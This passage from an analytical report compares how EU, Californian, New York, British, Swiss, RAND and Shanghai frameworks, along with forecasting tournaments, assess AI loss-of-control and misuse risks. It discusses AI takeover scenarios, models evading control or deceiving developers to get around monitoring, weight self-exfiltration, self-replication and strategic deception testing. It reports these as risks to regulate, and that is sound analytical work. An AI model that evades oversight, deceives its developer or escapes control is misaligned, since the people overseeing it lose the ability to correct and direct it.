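The Act has special rules for "systemic risks", which are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could do widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission's power to enforce those rules started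 on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The final text, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that a company must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
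- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes. For each risk it finds, it then follows the same steps:

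1. Write scenarios in which the risk could materialise.
2. Gather evidence from model tests, past incidents, forecasts and experts.
3. Model how each scenario leads to harm, and estimate the probability and severity.
4. Compare the result with acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards or restrict the model, and assess it again.

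Samwald and colleagues also require companies' reports to the EU's AI Office to compare each risk with and without safeguards. This makes it harder to mistakenly compare rows that assume different safeguards.

Like the Frontier Model Forum's categories, the list of four risks mixes causes with consequences, so companies have to decide for themselves how to avoid counting an event twice.

### Estimates and tiers in the EU Code

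The third step goes further than most companies did when the Code appeared. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself.

Companies can choose how to express their risk estimates. Samwald and colleagues accept a single word such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. If a company described loss of control as "moderate" and gave cyber offence a range in euros, nobody could tell which risk it thought was larger. If it used a matrix for both, it could rank the smaller risk higher, a problem Cox found when severe risks are rare and mild ones common.

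In the fourth step, the company divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, though they may also refer to how it tends to behave or to risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four, the company can use other criteria.

Each company sets its own tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but have to do so in advance so that they can't relax the limit just before a release. The limits still aren't comparable. One company might act when a model could help a trained biologist, and another only when it could help a novice, and neither tier would correspond to any particular level of loss-of-control risk.

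For each risk, companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. These forecasts could help them set priorities without comparing how severe the risks are. A company that expected to reach its next cyber tier in six months and its next loss-of-control tier in three years would have a reason to work on cyber safeguards first. It would still need to start early on any loss-of-control safeguard that took three years to develop.

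### The judgement on overall risk

Samwald and colleagues require companies to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and to explain how the tiers support that decision, but not to rank the risks against each other. METR (2025) follows the same two stages in a sample framework based mainly on the Code.

The overall judgement matters because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If the four risks were independent and each had a 1% yearly chance of causing severe harm, the yearly chance of at least one such harm would be about 3.9%. A company that accepts 1% for each risk has to decide whether it also accepts 3.9% in total.

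That calculation is possible only because it treats every severe harm alike. The limits in the earlier example of parallel registers allow up to 80 times as many expected deaths from takeover as from misuse, so if a company added expected deaths, its overall risk would depend almost entirely on takeover. If it instead called the overall risk acceptable whenever each part was, it would learn nothing new from the second stage. The Code seems to allow either approach.

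The Code is more helpful on how to handle weak evidence. It requires the safety margin to reflect uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards, and its recitals invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. For example, a company might accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of takeover but suspect its estimate is ten times too low. It could then require an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 or less before going ahead. Weak evidence on loss of control would then lead to more caution, as it does in Google DeepMind's framework.

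Samwald and colleagues also list features that help identify a systemic risk, including how fast it can develop, whether it can set off other risks and whether the damage is irreversible. This resembles multi-attribute scoring, except that the features aren't scored. E4, the permanent takeover without deaths, would clearly count as irreversible, so a company couldn't dismiss it just because nobody dies. But a company doesn't have to give irreversibility any particular weight when it estimates severity.

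### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code does rank different harms when it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Consequence | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
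| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The order of the deadlines probably reflects how quickly the authorities need to act to limit further damage. It isn't a ranking by severity, since a break-in has a shorter deadline than a death.

The deadlines depend on consequences, so an attack has the same deadline whether it is carried out by a criminal or by an AI system acting alone. The company would have to report a contained breakout like E5 within five days if the breach was serious. It would have ten days to report the pandemic (E2) on the basis of deaths alone, although the pandemic would probably disrupt infrastructure too. Loss of control has no reporting deadline of its own, so the company would not face one if an AI system escaped people's control but had not yet caused any of the listed harms,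 even though that might be the best time to intervene.

### What earlier drafts required

The drafters considered more demanding versions. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, an early draft required companies to sort the sources of each risk, such as dangerous capabilities, into tiers of severity.

The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, allowed companies to define tiers by expected harm, among other options. For each risk, companies had to include a tier they considered unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, they were to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Regulators could then have compared one company's cyber tier with another's, but not necessarily cyber offence with loss of control. Defining the tiers for every risk by expected harm would have come close to allowing that comparison too.

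That draft listed five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, which the drafters later removed. They described "loss of human oversight" both as a threat to public safety and as a possible cause of the other risks. Describing it as a cause makes double counting less likely.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for stricter duties for higher tiers and for "uncertain risks of severe harm". It also suggested that companies might need to treat intentional and unintentional risks differently, including cases of misalignment. The final version keeps separate tiers for each risk but drops the goal of a comparable scale across companies. A common scale would have been difficult to write in 2025, when hardly anyone had published numerical estimates for loss of control. Without a common scale, regulators can check that a company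 kept to its own limits but can't easily tell whether those limits were consistent.

### California's single threshold

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk in numbers. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws, covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work will materially contribute to one of two harms from a single incident:

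- death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The incident must also involve a model that does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

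Under California's SB 53, a model that escapes control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could also lead to enough deaths, injuries or damage. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these harms and the model's conduct together, which could suggest that any one item is enough.

We can apply the definition to the illustrative register:

| Entry | Is the harm large enough? | What the model does | Covered? |
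|---|---|---|---|
| E1: ransomware wave | Yes, at $5 billion, if the wave is one incident | Helps people carry out cyberattacks | Probably not |
| E2: pandemic | Yes | Gives expert help with a biological weapon | Yes |
| E3: takeover that kills everyone | Yes | Evades control | Yes |
| E4: takeover without deaths | Yes, if the $50 billion counts as property loss | Evades control | Probably |
| E5: contained breakout | No, at $10 million | Evades control | No |

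In E1, a criminal who directs an AI system throughout a ransomware attack provides human oversight, so the attack doesn't meet the definition, however much money it costs. The same attack could qualify if the criminal sets the system running and leaves it alone. The law therefore covers misuse for weapons, but it covers cyberattacks mainly when people aren't supervising them.

E4 probably meets the definition, but for the wrong reason. The definition counts the harm done while an AI system takes power, not the loss of human control itself. A permanent AI takeover that killed or injured no one and did $900 million in damage would fall outside it.

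The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from another source, which applies the marginal-risk argument to misuse. Legislators sensibly didn't extend the exclusion to evading control, where that argument is much weaker.

### Incidents that companies must report in California

Developers in California must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

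- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce such behaviour don't count.

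Loss of control has a much lower threshold here than in the definition of catastrophic risk. One injury is enough, and the deception category requires none. A developer might not have to report that someone used its model to injure ten people, but it would have to report a single injury from a model it couldn't control. This difference is reasonable because police and hospitals will usually notice a deliberate attack, whereas only the developer may know that its model has begun to evade monitoring.

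The Hugging Face intrusion shows how narrow the categories are. Accounts describe stolen credentials and data, not deaths or injuries, so unless the damage exceeded $1 billion, only the deception category could apply. A regulator would then have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had done things that OpenAI failed to notice. It would also have to decide whether their conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

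Large developers also have duties that mostly concern loss of control. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, by default every three months. They must also explain how they manage the risk that a model gets around oversight during that use. An AI system that sabotaged its developer's research would first appear inside the company, long before any customer used it.

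### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a standard that the Future of Privacy Forum described at the time as narrower than California's.

Read literally, that standard would exclude nearly every rare disaster. A pandemic with a likelihood of 0.5% a year isn't probable, and neither is a takeover with a likelihood of 0.01%. California's "foreseeable and material" is better suited to rare events, but it sets no numerical threshold. A developer could argue that a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction is too small to be material, and a critic could reply that 800,000 expected deaths a year are material.

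Later amendments brought the New York law close to California's, with the same threshold of 50 people. The main difference in incident reporting is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California usually gives them 15 days.

### What one low threshold does to very large harms

An event that kills 51 people and one that kills eight billion both exceed California's threshold, although the second kills about 157 million times as many. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lowering it matters to a company whose worst plausible accident would kill 75 people, but the difference is negligible on a scale that runs to eight billion.

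The low threshold is sensible for deciding which risks a company must manage at all. Legislators don't want a company to ignore an accident that kills 60 people just because worse things could happen. The low threshold also covers early, smaller failures that may give warning of larger ones.

The threshold becomes a problem if the company measures its progress by the chance of crossing it. Suppose one safeguard halves the yearly chance of an accident that kills 51 people, from 10% to 5%, and another halves the yearly chance of E3, from 0.01% to 0.005%. The first safeguard reduces the chance of a legally catastrophic event 1,000 times as much as the second. But it prevents fewer than three expected deaths a year, while the second prevents 400,000.

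The law doesn't require companies to make this mistake. A company may use several tiers of threshold in its framework, and the legislature's findings refer to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A company could, for example, add tiers at 5,000, 500,000 and 50 million deaths, and one for permanent loss of human control. But the definition doesn't require these tiers, so one company could comply with a single category while another used five.

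### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government was comparing different kinds of disasters long before it began to worry about AI. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely ones. They then place that scenario on a matrix with five levels of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five levels of impact.

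Officials score impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They combine the scores into one overall level. The bands for deaths and economic cost are:

| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1: minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2: limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
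| 3: moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4: significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5: catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

These bands separate a train crash from a severe flood, which is what emergency planners need, but they are of little use above a few thousand deaths. The government's pandemic scenario has up to 840,000 deaths, hundreds of times the minimum for the top level. If deaths in the illustrative register were spread evenly across the world's population, the register's pandemic would kill about 43,000 people in Britain and E3 about 69 million, and both would score 5 for deaths. The pandemic would rank as the greater risk because E3 falls in the lowest likelihood band.

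The British scale would capture E4 better than a count of deaths would, because its dimensions include security and government services. But none of these dimensions directly measures whether people can still remove their rulers.

The register covers AI mostly outside its matrix of acute risks, which are sudden emergencies. The 2023 edition discusses AI among chronic risks, which are long-term pressures that gradually weaken the economy or society, and notes that it could also affect acute risks. The 2025 edition likewise has no separate matrix entry for losing control of an AI system. The matrix does include cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power supplies, so AI-assisted misuse can be covered under existing entries. In effect, the register handles the two harms separately and gives ratings only to the risks on the matrix.

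The method changed after criticism from Parliament. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee argued that the government paid too little attention to unlikely but very severe risks. It objected to the assessment's two-year horizon, the secrecy around it, and officials' habit of treating risks separately when one disaster can set off another. The government replied in 2022 that it was already reviewing the method. It later extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept two years for malicious attacks.

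This was a sensible change for floods and terrorism, since nobody can predict a terrorist group's plans five years ahead. But it would give the two AI harms different assessment periods. Officials would assess misuse over two years because it is malicious, and would presumably assess loss of control over five. If each had a yearly probability of 0.1%, and officials reported the chance over the whole period, misuse would have about 0.2% and loss of control about 0.5%. An assessor would have to convert both to the same period before comparing them.

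A longer horizon doesn't solve the committee's main problem either. Over five years, the chance of E3 rises from 0.01% to about 0.05%, which is still in the lowest band. A "reasonable" worst case also excludes the most extreme versions of an event by design, and for AI those versions are the main reason to consider takeover.

### Switzerland's conversion to money

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection goes further than Britain by converting every kind of damage into francs. Its 2020 national risk analysis covered 44 hazards. For each, experts described a scenario and estimated the damage on 12 indicators, including deaths, injuries, harm to ecosystems, interrupted supplies, disorder and lost confidence in the state.

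Analysts then multiply each indicator by a marginal cost, the amount society would pay to prevent one more unit of that harm. They add the results to get a single figure for each scenario and plot it against how often they expect the scenario to occur. This is the expected-harm method, except that the prices for disorder and lost confidence are public and apply to every hazard. A critic who thinks the Swiss undervalue public order can change one price and recalculate the whole register.

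The method could put a dollar value on E4. Some of its indicators use person-days, the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days the harm lasts. Eight billion people living under AI rule for a year would be 2.92 trillion person-days. At an invented price of $100 per person-day, the loss would be $292 trillion a year. With a likelihood of 0.01%, E4's expected loss would be about $29 billion for each year of AI rule. The pandemic's expected loss is $275 billion if each life is valued at $10 million, and counting the first ten years of AI rule would put E4 above it. At $1 per person-day, E4 would exceed the pandemic only after more than 900 years of AI rule.

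Applying the Swiss approach gives E4 a value other than the cost of the changeover and shows which price the result depends on. But Swiss analysts designed their prices for disorder that ends, so the total for a permanent loss grows without limit unless someone decides how many years to count or how much to discount later years.

The Swiss also estimate the frequency of floods and power cuts, but for events that people cause on purpose, such as terrorism, they rate plausibility and use a separate diagram. They can therefore compare the damage from an attack with the damage from a flood, but not the overall risk. AI misuse would clearly belong with deliberate events. Loss of control would be hard to place, since no person intends it but an AI system might act as purposefully as an attacker. If the two ended up on different diagrams, an assessor couldn't rank their overall risk, even with the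 damage from both estimated in francs.

### RAND's comparison of global catastrophes

National registers cover harm to one country, so they leave out most of what distinguishes an existential outcome from other harms. A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and RAND published one for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The law defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction.

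In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues compared six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. AI had no record comparable to the craters and sky surveys they could use for asteroids, and they treated it largely as something that makes other catastrophes more likely or more severe, for instance by contributing to nuclear war or a pandemic. They also considered how AI could weaken institutions and people's ability to make their own decisions.

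Treating AI as an amplifier avoids counting an AI-assisted pandemic twice, since its deaths belong in the pandemic row. Anthropic similarly measures sabotage by the catastrophes it makes more likely. This approach works well for misuse and for an AI system that kills people with a known kind of weapon, but badly for E4, where AI has no existing catastrophe to amplify. An assessor who used only the other five hazards would have nowhere to record a permanent takeover that everyone survived.

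### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework that covers both misuse and loss of control. Chinese developers have no legal duty to follow it. The laboratory tested it on 18 models from Chinese, American and European companies in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The framework uses two thresholds for each risk. A red line marks an outcome that would be intolerable, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat that could lead to it. To set these lines, assessors consider where a model operates, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would make it possible. Each model then falls into one of three zones:

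- **Green:** the developer can release the model with routine monitoring.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control the release.
- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough.

The laboratory applied these zones to misuse risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to loss-of-control risks, such as self-replication and strategic deception. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and a few models built for step-by-step reasoning were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

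A yellow rating means that a developer should respond in a similar way to persuasion and self-replication, not that the two are equally harmful. To test persuasion, the laboratory measured how far a model changed the opinions of people or other models. To test self-replication, it checked whether the model could set up a working copy of itself on another machine. Neither result can be converted into an estimate of deaths, financial losses or loss of control.

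The shared zones are still more useful than Anthropic's shared words, because the developer can see from each colour what to do. But like other gates, they don't show which of two yellow risks a developer with too few staff should work on first.

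## How far takeover and misuse probabilities can be trusted

A developer choosing between two risks in the same coloured zone needs some idea of how likely each one is. Supporters of expected harm think a rough probability is enough. Opponents say nobody can estimate the chance of an AI takeover, so multiplying it by a death toll produces a meaningless number. Forecasters have been estimating such chances for years, for AI and for engineered diseases, and some of their short-term predictions about AI can now be checked against what happened.

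### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people estimate the chances of disaster from AI, disease, nuclear war and other causes. Eighty were experts on these risks, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future.

The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants forecast alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes on the distant questions, so they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

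The table gives each group's median answer for 2100. Here, "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
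| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters rated AI 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to end humanity, and experts rated it three times as likely. All the questions measured harm in deaths, so the answers don't cover a permanent takeover that everyone survives (E4 in the illustrative register).

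According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. But the two groups were still far apart at the end, and few people had changed their minds much. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because knowing colleagues' opinions is different from knowing the future. The background reading may also have influenced the answers on AI, since it listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%.

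The institute then brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group changed its views much. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and the answer to one of the best short-term questions they could find would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. They agreed much more about the next thousand years, for which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing, which matters for a register that measures risk per year.

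### From a century to a year

If the risk is the same every year, an assessor can convert a long-range probability with this formula:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − probability over the whole period)^(1/number of years)

Spread over the roughly 78 years from the end of the tournament to the end of 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI is about 1 in 20,500 a year, and the experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,560. The invented likelihood for E3, the takeover that kills everyone, is between them at 1 in 10,000. Both annual forecasts are well above 1 in 320,000, the likelihood at which E3 would have the same expected deaths as the pandemic (E2).

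But the forecasters didn't think the risk was constant. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. That averages about 1 in 80,000 a year up to 2030 and about 1 in 2,800 a year from 2030 to 2050. Experts put the chance by 2030 at 0.35%, or about 1 in 2,300 a year.

To convert a probability of AI catastrophe into a probability of extinction, we can assume that the share of AI catastrophes that end in extinction stays the same throughout. The 2100 medians imply a share of about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

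| Yearly chance of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year to 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 2,560 |
| Risk up to 2030 only | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 9,100 |

With the superforecasters' near-term figure, E3 drops below the pandemic. Their forecasts therefore support either order, depending on whether the assessor averages over the century or looks at the next few years. A register that compares risks for the coming year should use the near-term figure, although the long-term one matters for safeguards that take many years to build. These forecasts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

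### Newer surveys and forecasts

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel in May and June 2026. The median expert's answer depends heavily on how fast AI develops. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best humans.

| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
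|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the slow scenario implies a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 5,600 up to 2030. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 22,500 a year, 14 times the level at which E3 ties with the pandemic. But the question covers catastrophes that AI directly causes, not only takeovers, so E3 would rank first on these figures only if at least one in 14 of the extinctions came from a takeover.

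Surveys of AI researchers give higher numbers, partly because they cover more than extinction. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest of them since 2016, and in September 2026 it published answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that researchers gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average was 18.3%. The median had been 5% in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median researcher gave human-level AI a 2% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The rise is striking, but the 2019 survey used a different question and had only 296 respondents.

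Answers also vary widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the latest survey answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited replied, and staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. Even with good methods, though, answers depend on wording. Researchers in the latest survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

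The wording of the extinction question matters too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, used three versions. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, but 10% for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Because different people answered each version, no respondent contradicted themselves, but an assessor can't consistently take both medians at face value.

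An assessor can't easily put the 10% in a register because it combines E3 and E4, and because the general question has no deadline. Spread over a century, 10% is about 0.1% a year, but spread over 20 years it is about 0.5% a year.

Reporting can also change what a forecast means. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that 23% of its own members would later say that the scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 fitted best. The institute had presented this figure as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records the correction, which the institute made after a reader complained.

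Some people inside AI companies give much higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. That is at least 1% a year, more than 200 times the yearly average implied by the superforecasters' figure for the century. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, says about 50%, without giving a date. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% in an interview series described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The makers of the series acknowledge that their sample isn't representative, because they recruited through their own contacts and mostly reached people with something to say.

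Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures have no data behind them and make a guess sound scientific. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton seems partly to agree. He says in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". Shendruk is right that these figures aren't measurements, but whatever a company spends on preventing a takeover implies some probability.

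Adding language models to the panel doesn't help much. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models AI Impacts' general question. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers in the 2023 survey. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published human estimates. An assessor who used language models as extra experts, as Murray and colleagues do in their risk modelling, could therefore get a much narrower range without any new evidence.

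Loss of control was also given as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, and malicious use almost never was. Surveys of human researchers show more concern about misuse. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, a larger share than named any alignment problem, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* In the AI Impacts survey, according to Portfolio, about 70% were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. These surveys don't contradict the tournament, since someone can worry more about misuse because it is more likely and still think that takeover would kill more people on average.

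### Whether biological estimates are better grounded

Biological misuse looks easier to estimate, because pathogens exist, scientists understand how diseases spread, and past pandemics give some idea of the death toll. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the second estimate fell to 0.4%.

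These are already yearly rates. Over 78 years, 0.3% a year adds up to a 21% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% a year to 69%. Like the takeover figures, 0.3% isn't a measured frequency, because there is no undisputed case of a human-caused epidemic on this scale. A register also needs the death toll, which the study leaves open. At 0.3% a year, an epidemic that just reached 100,000 deaths would add 300 expected deaths a year, and one that killed five million would add 15,000.

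The experts also misjudged how soon the capability would arrive. Most thought that models wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but a test run alongside the study suggested that one model already had.

It is much less clear that doing well on such a test leads to more epidemics. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Some had language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

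This is the best evidence so far on whether AI gives beginners practical skill, and it is reassuring, but the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The group with models also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the models may have given a real benefit too small for the trial to confirm. The models dated from mid-2025, and novices may not be the people to worry about most, since a trained biologist stuck on one step could gain far more from the same model.

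The trial measures one step toward harm, just as laboratory tests of deception or self-replication measure one step toward loss of control. Assessors still lack the figures for attempts and deaths that Anterola and colleagues needed to estimate biological risk.

For the worst outcomes, the biological estimates may even be weaker than the takeover estimates. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight about extinction from AI but by a factor of 100 about extinction from an engineered pathogen. The organisers had kept the pathogen questions out of the main tournament for fear of spreading dangerous information, so the participants never debated them. Biological estimates seem better grounded for epidemics that resemble past ones, but this advantage is mostly illusory for a disease that kills a tenth of humanity or more.

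### What the forecasting record can settle

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

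| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Questions on long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters may have put the probability of takeover too low as well, but a takeover requires more than capable AI. The system also has to have harmful goals, escape its safeguards and defeat the people who try to stop it. Forecasters who were badly wrong about test scores could still be right about how likely those steps are.

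In the 2026 panel, moving from slow to rapid progress multiplied the median expert's estimated chance of a catastrophe by about 12 for 2030 and by five for 2050 and 2100. A forecaster who had wrongly assumed slow progress might therefore need to raise a takeover estimate by a factor of about five to 12. Even a factor of five would raise the superforecasters' near-term figure from 1 in 450,000 to 1 in 90,000, which would put E3 back above the pandemic. That correction is substantial, but the superforecasters would still disagree with Hubinger.

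The institute also found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-range questions and views about long-term risk. We therefore can't pick out the best short-range forecasters and adopt their probability of takeover.

Waiting won't settle which group's forecast to trust either. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of reaching 2100 without going extinct from AI, and experts gave it 97%. The ratio is only 1.03, so if humanity does survive, people in 2100 will have almost no reason to prefer one group's forecast to the other's. Forecasts of smaller events will provide more of a test. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Those forecasts could be resolved fairly soon, but they concern events far more like a wave of ransomware attacks than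 a takeover.

### The argument that frameworks imply too much confidence

In their 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that safety frameworks should include numbers even when the probabilities are poor. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, though the three write for themselves. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none included a method for estimating probabilities or a limit on the risk the company would accept after applying safeguards.

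They argue roughly that a framework lists the dangers its writers foresaw and tests for the abilities behind them, but the list may be incomplete, the tests may miss an ability that a model has, and the safeguards may fail. In their view, a company that goes ahead anyway is acting as though the risk from all three is acceptably low. If it hasn't estimated that risk, its confidence has no stated basis.

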